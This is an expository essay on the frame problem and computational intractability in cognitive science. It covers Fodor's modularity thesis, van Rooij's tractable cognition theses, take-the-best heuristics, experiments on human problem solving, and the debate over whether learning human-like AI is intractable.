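In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, Dietrich and Fields (1995) use Fodor's own premises to argue against him. People often discover only afterwards that something was relevant. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's genetics in the early twentieth century, they thought it competed with Darwin's theory of evolution rather than being part of it. A reasoner that must never overlook relevant evidence can't safely discard anything, so it would have to check every fact in the universe before accepting any hypothesis. No computer could do that, and Dietrich and Fields argue that no physical system could either. They conclude that Fodor has described an ideally rational being rather than a human.

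They make a similar point about keeping beliefs up to date. You believe there are no horses on the moon, but you probably never stored that belief. You produced it when the question came up. A mind that checked all its beliefs against each new one would first have to produce them all.

Parts of Dietrich and Fields's argument go too far. They count any system that prunes its evidence as a module, but Fodor defines a module as a system that the mind's architecture cuts off from most information more or less permanently. Forgetting can be temporary, since a person who forgets about the veal today may remember it tomorrow. They also write that Fodor's ideal thinker would solve problems that are "either undecidable or intractable", as if it made little difference which. No program can solve an undecidable problem on every input, even with unlimited time, while a program can solve many intractable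 problems by brute force if it runs long enough. Dietrich and Fields prove neither property for a defined problem of relevance.

Their diagnosis of the hidden ideal doesn't depend on these details. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) also trace the supposed intractability of classical rationality to the assumption that a reasoner finds the best answer, copes with every domain, or both.

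Dietrich and Fields propose a "promiscuous" search in place of the ideal. The mind would compare a new hypothesis with the obviously relevant beliefs and also with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, perhaps just in the form of the symbols. Most comparisons would be useless, but a few would reveal connections that no fixed rule would have found. They call the proposal inchoate and report no test of it.

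### Is relevance beyond any program?

Some theorists go further than Fodor and claim that picking out what is relevant is not computation at all, however much time is available. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued along these lines in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), and Jaeger and colleagues extended the argument in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024).

They start from agency. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so it has goals of its own, and what matters to it depends on those goals and on affordances, the things an object or place allows it to do. A screwdriver drives screws, but it can also open paint tins or wedge a window, and its next use depends on who is holding it, what they want and what else is within reach. Nobody can write down a complete list of such uses. They argue that a program works within a set of possibilities somebody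 defined beforehand, while organisms keep finding opportunities outside any such set.

This is different from intractability. The change test is a well-defined problem that a program can solve by checking every situation, given enough time. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman object to an earlier step, in which somebody fixes the list of facts and the rule. If they are right, the theorems describe a task that organisms face only after the important work is done, and a faster machine would not help with that work. The problem they raise is not quite the same as undecidability either, because undecidable problems also have exact definitions.

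The argument from affordances is incomplete, because a program might be able to generate uses that nobody can list in full. A short program can produce any whole number from ten digits, even though no list of the whole numbers is complete. Similarly, a program that represents shapes, materials and forces might work out that a screwdriver can wedge a window without having "window wedge" on a list. To show that relevance is beyond computation, one would have to show that some uses can't be generated from any fixed vocabulary, however basic.

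Dietrich and Fields had already published an argument that, if sound, rules out the stronger claim. It relies on Fields's earlier conclusion, drawn from the quantum theory of measurement, that a computation can fully describe any measurable behaviour of a physical system. Picking up a screwdriver and wedging a window with it is measurable behaviour, so some program could reproduce it. The possible objection that a simulated organism has no goals of its own, and that nothing really matters to it, concerns what it is to be an agent and is compatible with a program picking out the same facts as a person does.

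## What does the tractable cognition view say, and do people fit it?

In *Tractable Cognition* (2003), and again in a 2008 article, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that theories of cognition must propose tractable functions, because brains have limited time and space. A program might pick out the same facts as a person and still be a poor theory of that person if it needed a billion years to do so. A function pairs inputs with outputs. For relevance, the input might be a set of beliefs and a question, and the output the beliefs that bear on the question.

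The requirement can rule out a theory before anyone runs an experiment. If a psychologist proposes that people perform a certain task, and that task is intractable, people must be doing something else. How many theories this rules out depends on what counts as tractable.

### Polynomial time or small parameters

Many researchers take "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time, which van Rooij calls the P-Cognition thesis. They disagree about what to do when a theory doesn't meet this standard. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater wanted to abandon logic-based models of everyday reasoning, because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. Hector Levesque preferred to adjust the logic. Van Rooij sides with Levesque. She thinks one result can't discredit a whole framework, and she notes that there are also intractability results for the Bayesian models Oaksford and Chater favour.

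She also thinks polynomial time is too strict a standard, because it treats the input as a single lump. Her alternative, the FPT-Cognition thesis, uses fixed-parameter tractability. Let $n$ be the size of the input and $k$ some feature of it, called a parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for $k$ if an algorithm solves every instance in time proportional to at most

$$f(k) \cdot n^a$$

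where $a$ is a constant and $f$ depends only on $k$. The function $f$ may explode, but growth in the rest of the input does little harm. According to the thesis, the functions that minds compute are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

Suppose a reasoner has $n$ beliefs, and some pairs of them contradict each other. Can she remove every contradiction by giving up at most $k$ beliefs? This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, and trying every set of beliefs takes about $2^n$ steps. A better method starts with any contradictory pair. She must give up at least one of the two beliefs, so the method tries removing the first and, separately, the second, then does the same with the next pair that still conflicts. Each choice uses up one of the $k$ beliefs she may give up, so there are at most $2^k$ sequences of choices, and the running time is roughly proportional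 to $2^k \cdot n$.

With a million beliefs and $k = 20$, the method takes about a trillion steps, or 17.5 minutes at a billion steps a second. Checking all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ sets of beliefs would be infeasible. But with $k = 40$ the same method would take about 35 years, so $k$ has to be small.

Not every parameter helps in this way. Suppose a railway wants to place $k$ repair depots so that every station has a depot or is one stop from a station that does. Trying every set of $k$ stations takes about $n^k$ steps, and theorists doubt that any algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable here. For any fixed $k$, $n^k$ is a polynomial, but this is little comfort when $k$ is in the exponent. Van Rooij compares the growth rates on an imaginary machine that performs 10,000 steps a second. With $k = 10$, the times are:

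| Size of input | $2^n$ steps | $n^{10}$ steps | $2^{10} \cdot n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.75 minutes | 32 years | 2 seconds |
| 50 | 3,600 years | 310,000 years | 5 seconds |
| 100 | $4 \times 10^{18}$ years | 320 million years | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | more than $10^{289}$ years | $3 \times 10^{18}$ years | 1.7 minutes |

A debate about vision shows how a parameter can change the interpretation of a hardness proof. John Tsotsos modelled a form of visual search as the problem of finding a set of pixels that together match a target well enough. He proved that this problem was NP-hard and concluded that its difficulty was exponential in the number of pixels. Kube replied with an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of pixels, multiplied by the largest brightness value. For 1,000 pixels and a maximum brightness of 256, that is about 256 million steps, whereas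 a search through all sets of pixels would take $2^{1000}$. The proof was correct, but the problem is only hard if brightness values can be enormous, which they are not in vision.

The FPT-Cognition thesis is less precise than the polynomial version, because "small" has no formal definition. The thesis would be empty if any parameter were allowed, since any problem is manageable when its input is small enough. Van Rooij therefore says that psychologists have to establish by observation which features stay small. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) applies the same standard to artificial intelligence in stricter terms, stating that an algorithm exponential in the parameter is still effective when the parameter is guaranteed to be small.

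### What "the mind uses a heuristic" leaves out

Some cognitive scientists keep an intractable theory and add that the mind uses a heuristic to carry out the computation it describes. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) argues that this doesn't rescue the theory.

Suppose a psychologist claims that people pick out exactly the relevant facts, and that they do this by considering whatever comes to mind first. The two claims lead to the same predictions in many situations, but not for the student with the chessboard and the dominoes. On the first claim, he should have considered the colours of the squares, and on the second he might well not have. In such a case, evidence for either claim is evidence against the other. The psychologist also still can't explain how anybody gets the right answer when the heuristic gives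 the wrong one.

She might reply that the heuristic fails in only a few cases. If there were finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to them in a table and use the heuristic for everything else. This would solve an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Assuming P does not equal NP, the heuristic must therefore fail on infinitely many inputs. Those failures can still be a tiny share of all inputs, though, and a person meets only finitely many inputs in a lifetime.

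She might also say that the heuristic gives nearly the right answer. We can test this claim on Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, which holds that people decide which beliefs to accept by satisfying as many constraints between them as possible. A positive constraint is a reason to accept both of two beliefs or neither, and a negative constraint is a reason to accept just one. Finding the best set of beliefs to accept is NP-hard. Suppose a fast heuristic always came within three beliefs of the best set. For 100 beliefs, there are only 166,751 ways to change three or fewer of its verdicts (counting no change), so a program could try them all and keep the best. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of errors, so no fast heuristic can stay within a fixed number of errors on every input unless P equals NP.

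A heuristic might find an answer that satisfies almost as many constraints as the best one but accepts very different beliefs. Whether this counts as success depends on what the person needs. Van Rooij recommends including the required accuracy in the definition of the task, then asking whether the new task is tractable.

A collection of heuristics doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Suppose that for every input, at least one heuristic in a fixed collection gives the right answer. A program could quickly run them all, but it would still have to identify the right answer. If it could always do that quickly, it could solve the original problem quickly.

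The most promising reply is that the heuristic works on the inputs people actually meet. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this may be true, but they point out that the reply changes the theory. The theory now describes a restricted task, which the procedure performs exactly and quickly, so the procedure no longer needs to be called a heuristic. The theorist then has to explain which inputs are in the restricted set and why those are the ones that matter. Otherwise, she could exclude any awkward case after the fact.

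It is also easy to choose a restriction that doesn't help. Settling for an answer that is good enough, as Herbert Simon thought people do and Gigerenzer has similarly suggested, doesn't necessarily save work. Satisfying a chosen number of clauses in a formula can be as hard as satisfying as many as possible. Guessing whether a formula is satisfiable is also believed to be intractable if the guesses must beat a coin toss by a fixed margin on every formula. If every clause has at most two parts, a program can quickly find out whether all of them can be true together. But if they can't, finding the largest number that can is NP-hard, even with two-part clauses. The problem is tractable when short clauses are combined with a low enough target. Intuition is a poor guide to which restrictions help, so someone has to prove it case by case.

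Some theorists answer that people don't compute the intractable function but only behave as if they did. Wright and van Rooij, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, consider five meanings of "as if" and conclude that none of them avoids the problem. Intractability theorems are about which outputs follow from which inputs, so they apply to anything that reliably behaves as if it were computing the function, whatever its internal process.

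The restriction argument still allows heuristics to explain some things. A fully specified heuristic can predict what somebody will do on every input, including their mistakes. The models in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, by Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, are specified in this detail. Each gives the probability of every sequence of planning operations a person might carry out in a given environment. But to explain why a heuristic succeeds as often as it does, the theorist must say something about the inputs. This was also the unanswered part of Fodor's challenge.

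### Which restrictions would make relevance tractable?

The theorems about the change test allow any formula and any situation. Several restrictions would make the test feasible, and each requires something different to be true of the world.

Stable surroundings are the simplest case. Suppose a reasoner has a million yes-or-no facts, but only 20 of them vary across the situations she will ever face. Those 20 allow 1,048,576 different situations. If working out the answer in each one takes a million steps, she can build a complete table of answers in the same 17.5 minutes as before. She can then compare rows to find which of the 20 facts matter. If the rule also stays the same, she never has to build the table again.

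A second restriction allows every fact to vary but assumes that only a few are relevant. Suppose at most $k$ are, and that she doesn't know which. Whether one of them makes a difference depends only on the other $k - 1$. If each fact is as likely to be true as false, every relevant fact therefore has an influence of at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}$$

With ten relevant facts, the lowest influence a relevant fact can have is one in 512, and about 1,500 random trials give a 95 per cent chance of detecting any given relevant fact. Sampling failed on the ticket machine with forty questions because 41 facts were relevant, so the influence of each could be as low as one in $2^{40}$.

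She doesn't even have to test the facts one at a time. She can set aside hundreds of thousands of irrelevant facts at once, whereas Dennett's R2D1 discarded irrelevant implications one by one. Suppose she has found two situations that have different answers and differ in all million facts. She makes a third situation by taking half of the facts from the first and the other half from the second. Its answer must differ from the answer in one of the original two. She keeps the third situation and the original whose answer differs from it, which now differ in only half a million facts, and repeats the procedure. After 20 rounds, the two remaining situations differ in a single fact, and that fact passes the change test.

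Like sampling, though, this only works if she can quickly work out the answer in each situation. She also has to assume that few facts are relevant, because checking this would mean proving that all the others are irrelevant.

A third restriction limits how facts interact. Suppose 1,000 facts fall into 100 groups of ten, and no condition in the rule connects facts from different groups. A program can then check each group separately, trying 102,400 settings in total instead of as many as $2^{1000}$. Knowledge rarely divides this neatly, but low treewidth has a similar effect on networks that don't split completely. In Thagard's theory, the negative constraints cause the difficulty. Van Rooij proved that the time to find the best set of beliefs grows with $2^c \cdot n^3$, where $c$ is the number of negative constraints and $n$ the number of beliefs. With ten negative constraints and 100 beliefs,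 that is about a billion steps.

These results identify conditions that would make deciding what is relevant tractable, but nobody has shown that everyday problems meet any of them. Fodor's examples suggest that the third condition sometimes fails, since the harvest in Uganda can affect a meeting in London. It is more plausible that many everyday decisions approximately meet one of the conditions, and that people do badly when none holds. In the nine-dot puzzle, for example, the size of the dots matters, though it is irrelevant in nearly every other puzzle.

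### Parallel brains, small inputs and rare worst cases

Some critics object that results about step-by-step machines don't apply to the brain because it works in parallel. Van Rooij replies that $S$ processors can reduce the time by a factor of at most $S$, which helps as little against exponential growth as faster hardware does. Even if each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could test a separate combination of facts at the same time, together they could handle only about 36 more facts than one neuron alone. As the number of facts grew, the brain would need exponentially more neurons to keep up, and it would run out of space for them.

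Randomness does not easily solve the problem either. Mole explains that, under plausible assumptions, true randomness has no real advantage over the imitation randomness that an ordinary computer can generate.

Van Rooij accepts the objection that people often deal with small inputs, and the FPT-Cognition thesis counts a task as tractable if its whole input is small. Mole's example is checking whether a set of sentences is consistent, which is easy if the set fits in working memory. But the small-input case doesn't cover relevance, where the difficulty is getting from everything a person knows to a set small enough to hold in mind.

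The objection that worst cases are rare is harder to answer. Van Rooij says that if the hard inputs never occur, the theory describes too broad a task, and the theorist should analyse the restricted one. She adds that the average case is often no better. Finding one particular subset of $n$ beliefs by checking every subset in turn takes $2^n$ checks at worst and half as many on average, and both numbers are exponential. This second reply works for blind search, but cleverer methods can be fast on most inputs and slow on a few. In random satisfiability problems, for example, the hard cases cluster at intermediate ratios of clauses to variables, between the low ratios that make a solution likely and the high ones that rule one out.

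Mole says that for their work to have direct consequences for cognitive science, complexity theorists would have to find a naturally occurring problem that is hard in a significant share of the cases people meet. The problem would also have to stay hard when people are allowed errors of an ordinary human size, and be no easier for a reasoner that uses chance. In 2025 he wrote that such results "remain elusive". The tractable cognition thesis can still rule out a theory on which people solve every instance of a hard problem exactly, but it can't yet show that a theory with occasional failures is wrong unless we know how often the failures should occur.

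Other critics think the thesis permits too much. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt consider anything above quadratic time too complex for a mind. But a polynomial method isn't always the faster one. A method that takes $2^{10} + n$ steps is faster than one that takes $n^2$ steps when there are more than 32 items. With 1,000 items, the first takes 2,024 steps and the second takes a million.

### Take-the-best

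The critics who want very simple procedures have one in mind. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed the take-the-best rule in 1996 for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two towns has more inhabitants. The person has a list of cues, in order of how reliably each has pointed to the right answer in the past. She then does the following:

1. Look at the first cue.
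2. If it favours one of the two towns, choose that town and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go to the next cue. If the cues run out, guess.

Suppose her cues are whether the town is a capital, has an airport, has a university and has a professional football team:

| Cue | Weight | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 8 | no | no |
| Airport | 4 | yes | no |
| University | 2 | no | yes |
| Football team | 1 | no | yes |

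Neither town is a capital, so she goes on to the airport cue, chooses A and never considers the other two cues. A person who added up the weights would also choose A, by 4 to 3. Take-the-best always gives the same answer as the weighted sum when each weight is larger than all the later ones put together, as in this table, because later cues can then never outweigh an earlier one. If all four cues were equally informative, the weighted sum would favour B by two to one, and take-the-best would lose accuracy.

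The rule can even beat a weighted sum when people have to learn the weights from a few examples. A method with many weights may fit chance patterns in those examples, while take-the-best needs only an order for the cues. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) accept that people can use features of their environment to draw highly accurate inferences from very little information. In a later paper, Rich and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind move the intractable work from the individual to evolution, which has to find the good rules.

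Take-the-best meets the demand that van Rooij and colleagues make of heuristics, since we can say exactly when it matches the weighted sum. But it covers only the last stage of the relevance problem, because the person starts with a short list of cues already selected. The rule doesn't explain why she considers airports and not the price of fish.

### Tests on people

Experiments have mostly tested whether problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people. Participants didn't have to find a few relevant facts among many, because the experimenters gave them everything that mattered and little else. The results therefore tell us more about the tractable cognition view in general than about how people decide what is relevant.

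One test used Dedre Gentner's theory that people understand an analogy by finding the best match between the relations in two domains. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system, for instance, matches electrons to planets because both go round something larger. Finding the best match is NP-hard, but Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues proved in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the match contains few objects. People should then do well with few objects and get worse as the number rises.

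*Why is a raven like a writing desk?* (2015), a thesis at Radboud University, tests this prediction in an experiment. Participants saw squares on both sides of a divided screen and had to identify which ones corresponded. When there were more squares, they took longer and found worse matches. This fits the prediction, but almost any theory of analogy would lead us to expect the same. A sharper test would keep the number of matched objects small and increase the rest of the material. If the number of objects is the parameter that matters, the extra material should slow people down only moderately.

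Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, studied how people solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Twenty people tried eight such problems on a computer, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. They earned more the closer they came to the highest possible value.

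People found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts. Random search would have found it in about 10 per cent, given that people tried an average of only 14 different sets out of about 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack. Success on individual problems ranged from 2.7 to 74.4 per cent. People came close to the maximum value far more often than they found the best set. The sets they chose averaged 97.4 per cent of the maximum, compared with 85.3 per cent for a randomly filled knapsack. Sets with higher values were only slightly closer in content to the best set, with an average correlation of −0.22 between a set's value and its distance from the best set.

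To measure difficulty, Murawski and Bossaerts used an algorithm that builds on a "greedy" rule, which always adds the item with the most value per kilogram that still fits. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are a 6-kilogram lamp worth $66 and two 5-kilogram clocks worth $50 each. The greedy rule takes the lamp, has no room for a clock and ends with $66, although the two clocks are worth $100. The fuller algorithm first tries every choice of $k$ items and completes each one with the greedy rule. Here $k = 1$ is enough, because starting with one clock leaves room only for the other.

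People did worse on problems that needed a higher $k$ and on problems with more items. Their first few choices tended to follow the greedy rule. They then swapped items in and out, and on the harder problems, those who replaced several items at once did better. Another exact method, dynamic programming, stores a table of partial results. The size of that method's input didn't predict how well people did. Murawski and Bossaerts had expected this, because the method would need about 109 bits of memory for even their first problem, far more than people can hold in mind.

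With only eight problems, the study couldn't fully separate these measures. The correlation between value and weight, for instance, also predicted success, perhaps because it makes the ratios harder to rank, but it explained nothing beyond what $k$ did. People also kept working long after they had stopped making gains, and those who found the best set, often quickly, didn't seem to realise that they had. We would expect this of an NP-hard optimisation problem, where even someone who has the best answer may have no quick way to tell that nothing better exists.

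Later experiments used a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. In one, 24 people had up to 110 seconds to decide whether they could turn on a whole row of light bulbs. Each bulb had three switches, which stood for the parts of a clause, and one switch in the right position was enough to light it. Each problem had five variables, and switches for the same variable had to move together. Another 23 people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a route of at most a given length could connect all 20 cities on a map. These results can be compared with those of an earlier experiment, in which people had 25 seconds to decide whether a knapsack with six available items could reach a target value.

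On average, people answered 87 per cent of the bulb problems correctly, 85 per cent of the route problems and 83 per cent of the knapsack problems. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. In all three, people did worst on problems near the threshold between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable, where computer algorithms also need the most time. On the bulb and route problems, people also spent longer on these hard cases.

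A finer measure is the distance between the target and the best achievable result. If the shortest route is 100 kilometres, it is harder to tell whether a route of 99 kilometres exists than whether one of 50 does. This distance accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in average accuracy between route problems and 47 per cent between knapsack problems, but only 17 per cent between bulb problems. In the bulb problems, the effect of distance was hard to separate from the effect of the answer being yes or no, because the distance was zero whenever the answer was yes.

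These findings suggest that some of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves and affects brains and computers alike. They are much weaker evidence about the exponential growth at the centre of the tractable cognition thesis, because each kind of problem had a fixed size. Five variables have only 32 settings and six items only 64 combinations, so a patient person could search either task completely with pencil and paper. The route problems are more informative, because twenty cities allow more than $10^{16}$ routes and people still judged most of the maps correctly within 40 seconds.

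Results from other areas are mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on how people learn categories, interpret sentences and reason about each other. In several cases, the polynomial version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version fits. But in one case of social reasoning, the tasks people find harder are not the ones complexity theory classes as harder.

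## Is it cheap to find a good shortcut?

Take-the-best takes almost no time to use once the cues are in a good order, but finding that order can be very slow. Other heuristics can also take much longer to find than to run.

### Putting the cues in order

Three cues have 6 possible orders, and four have 24. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on German cities with nine cues, which have 362,880 possible orders. Twenty cues have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, and a computer that tried a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all.

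Take-the-best avoids this search by ranking the cues by validity. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers among the comparisons where it gives an answer at all, and a program can calculate it for every cue in one pass through a list of examples. But Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, show that this ranking can miss a perfect order. Suppose somebody knows which town is larger in four pairs and wants to put three cues in order:

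| Pair | The smaller town | The larger town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has a football team | has a university |
| 2 | has a university | is a capital |
| 3 | has a university | is a capital with a football team |
| 4 | is a capital | is a capital with a university and a football team |

The capital cue gives an answer for pairs 2 and 3 and is right both times, so its validity is 1. The football cue is right in two cases out of three, and the university cue in two out of four. Take-the-best therefore checks capitals first, then football teams, then universities, and gets pair 1 wrong. If it checked universities before football teams, it would get all four pairs right. The football cue has the higher validity only because of pair 3, which the capital cue has already decided.

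Schmitt and Martignon propose a greedy method that takes this into account. It chooses the cue that makes the fewest mistakes, sets aside the pairs that this cue settles, and chooses the next cue by its mistakes on the remaining pairs. They prove that this method always finds a perfect order if there is one. If there isn't, it can do badly, as in this example with four cues:

| Pair | The smaller town | The larger town |
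|---|---|---|
| 1 | has a football team | has none of the four features |
| 2 | is a capital with a football team | is a capital |
| 3 | has an airport | has a football team |
| 4 | has a university | has a football team |

The greedy method puts the capital cue first because it makes no mistakes, as it never distinguishes between any two of these towns. The airport and university cues make one mistake each and the football cue makes two, so the football cue goes last. This order gets all four pairs wrong, whereas any order that starts with the football cue gets pairs 3 and 4 right. On a similar list with 100 cues, the greedy method makes 100 mistakes, while another order would make only two.

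Finding the order of cues that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Schmitt and Martignon prove this by a reduction from the vertex cover problem, in which a reasoner has to remove every contradiction by giving up as few beliefs as possible. They create one cue for each belief and one extra cue, and choose the towns so that putting a belief's cue before the extra cue causes one mistake. Putting the cues of two contradictory beliefs both after the extra cue also causes one mistake. The lowest possible number of mistakes is then the smallest number of beliefs the reasoner has to give up.

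Finding a nearly best order is also hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an order whose mistakes stay within a fixed multiple of the minimum, even a thousand times the minimum. More data doesn't solve this problem. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of cues, so a learner may have enough examples but too little time to find the order that fits them best.

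These results matter only when there are many cues. A computer can try all 362,880 orders of the nine German cues in moments. For twenty cues, a program can work through sets of cues instead of every order, because the mistakes a cue adds depend on which cues come before it, not on their order. Twenty cues form only about a million sets. According to *Randomized Algorithms*, marketing researchers inferring how shoppers rank product features have used an exact method, dynamic programming, for small problems and a greedy method for larger ones.

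Some restrictions on the examples also make the task easy. Suppose every town has all the features except at most one. If a town without an airport is smaller than a town without a university, the airport cue has to come before the university cue. Each such comparison puts one cue ahead of another, and a program can quickly find an order that satisfies them all unless they form a cycle. If they do, the program has to choose which comparisons to get wrong, and the problem is NP-hard again.

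### Adapting a whole toolbox

Take-the-best is one of about a dozen heuristics that Gigerenzer and his colleagues have proposed. They call the collection the adaptive toolbox, and they hold that evolution and learning have fitted it to people's surroundings. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, argue that this fitting is an intractable problem in its own right. One of them had already described a formal model in a master's thesis, Sweers (2015), *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*. It has four parts:

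- An environment is a list of situations. Each situation specifies which facts are true and which actions would be satisfactory. If somebody is hungry and the sun is shining, for example, eating an ice cream and eating a sandwich might both be satisfactory.
- A heuristic is a list of questions about single facts. A "yes" leads to an action and a "no" leads to the next question, with a default action at the end.
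- A selector is a list of the same kind that leads to heuristics instead of actions.
- The toolbox's ecological rationality is the fraction of situations in which it chooses a satisfactory action.

With $n$ facts, a person can use such a toolbox in at most about $2n^2$ steps. For 1,000 facts, that is two million steps, which would take two milliseconds at a billion steps a second.

Adapting the toolbox means finding one of limited size that reaches a required level of ecological rationality. Sweers proved that this is NP-hard by a reduction from dominating set, the problem of placing a limited number of repair depots on a railway so that every station has a depot or is one stop from a station that does. A small example shows the connection. Suppose a fault at any station sets off the alarm there and at every station one stop away. A controller should send an engineer if there is a fault and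 do nothing otherwise, but her rule can check only $k$ alarms. The rule works in every situation exactly when each station has one of those $k$ alarms or is one stop from a station that does. The depots must meet the same condition, so choosing the alarms is as hard as placing the depots, even though any particular rule is easy to follow.

Rich and colleagues extended this result in 2020 to two other theories: that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, and that people use heuristics that balance the quality of a decision against the thinking it requires. In their general version, a scoring rule rates each action in each situation from 0 to 1, and the task is to find a design for a mind, from some permitted class, that reaches a required average score. They proved that finding such a design is intractable for all three theories. A mind that always searches every option for the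 best one would be easy to evolve, because the same short program would work in every environment, but it would take far too long to make a decision.

An obvious objection is that evolution has no goal and works by random variation and selection, rather than by running a program to find the best design. Rich and colleagues reply that their definition doesn't require the best design, and that random search can't overcome the limits on tractable computation. This is a good answer about how evolution searches, but the theorem covers every environment that could be part of the input, and they don't show that our ancestors' environment was one of the hard ones.

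Sweers found that a toolbox can adapt in polynomial time under certain restrictions on the environment. But in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich and colleagues tried several plausible extra assumptions, and the problem stayed intractable under all of them.

Restricting the problem to a few facts clearly helps. With ten facts, there are 5,760 ways to choose and order three questions, if each question is about a different fact and asks either whether it is true or whether it is false. A program can try them all and give each question the action that suits most of the situations in which it gets a "yes". With 1,000 facts and ten questions, there are about $10^{33}$ ways.

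Even then, someone would have to show that evolution uses the restriction. A program that finds good toolboxes quickly is no evidence that mutation and selection would find them. Wellner, Wareham and van Rooij raise this doubt even for a very simple environment with as few as ten cues. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that minds can solve, but they acknowledge that this is not yet an explanation.

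### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Some of the same researchers have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and she has a way of drawing such examples at random. She needs a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, such that

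$$\Pr_s\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a randomly drawn situation of size $n$, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that are human-like in that situation. If two behaviours out of ten are human-like, the program must choose a human-like one slightly more than 20 per cent of the time. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

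Van Rooij and colleagues proved that this problem is intractable, despite the low standard. They start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Somebody supplies random examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling which is the case is intractable. A fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem would make it easy:

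1. Give the method the examples and let it produce a program.
2. Test the program on new examples.
3. If it clearly beats a coin toss, the perfect program exists. If it keeps failing after many attempts, the perfect program almost certainly doesn't.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". According to the abstract of a talk at MathPsych, a mathematical psychology conference, it follows that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The researchers don't reject the idea that thinking is computation. They want cognitive scientists to use AI to build and test theories, but they object to treating AI systems as minds.

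Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof doesn't support this conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem as learning from examples of human behaviour, but in their proof the examples can come from any source that a program can sample in polynomial time. Dr Ingenia's method might work on human examples but fail on the ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it wouldn't help with step 1. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

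Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the proof to a different task. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being about people, so one could replace human behaviour with labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. The same argument would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but programs learned to do it years ago. The argument would even apply to learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

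Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than the real task of building human-like AI, which must therefore be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder by requiring the method to handle sources that have nothing to do with people.

To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it is hard. Guerzhoy considers the suggestion that people can carry out any algorithm, so human data must include the hard cases. But people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Including what they write down in the examples may make learning much easier, while leaving it out may make the task unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

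The low standard also creates a problem for the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues chose it to make the theorem stronger, since a task that is hard at a low standard is also hard at a higher one. But if we apply it to real human behaviour, a program could pass by returning greetings and guessing at random otherwise, provided greetings are common enough. The formal task is then probably easy for human behaviour, although building a system with human-level cognition may be very difficult.

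Researchers still make the argument from intractability despite the dispute. A 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* argues that people build AI systems in hours, months or years rather than eons, so existing systems can't realistically have the domain-general capacities that humans have. On this basis, it criticises researchers who want to replace human participants in experiments with AI systems. There may be good reasons not to replace them, but the theorem provides one only if human behaviour is among the hard sources.

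### Every environment and the actual one

The theorems about cues, toolboxes and human-like behaviour all rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work in every environment, but none shows that the environment we live in is hard. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, which is NP-complete even though a program can quickly solve any formula whose clauses have at most two parts. A particular formula is therefore not necessarily hard just because it is an instance of SAT.

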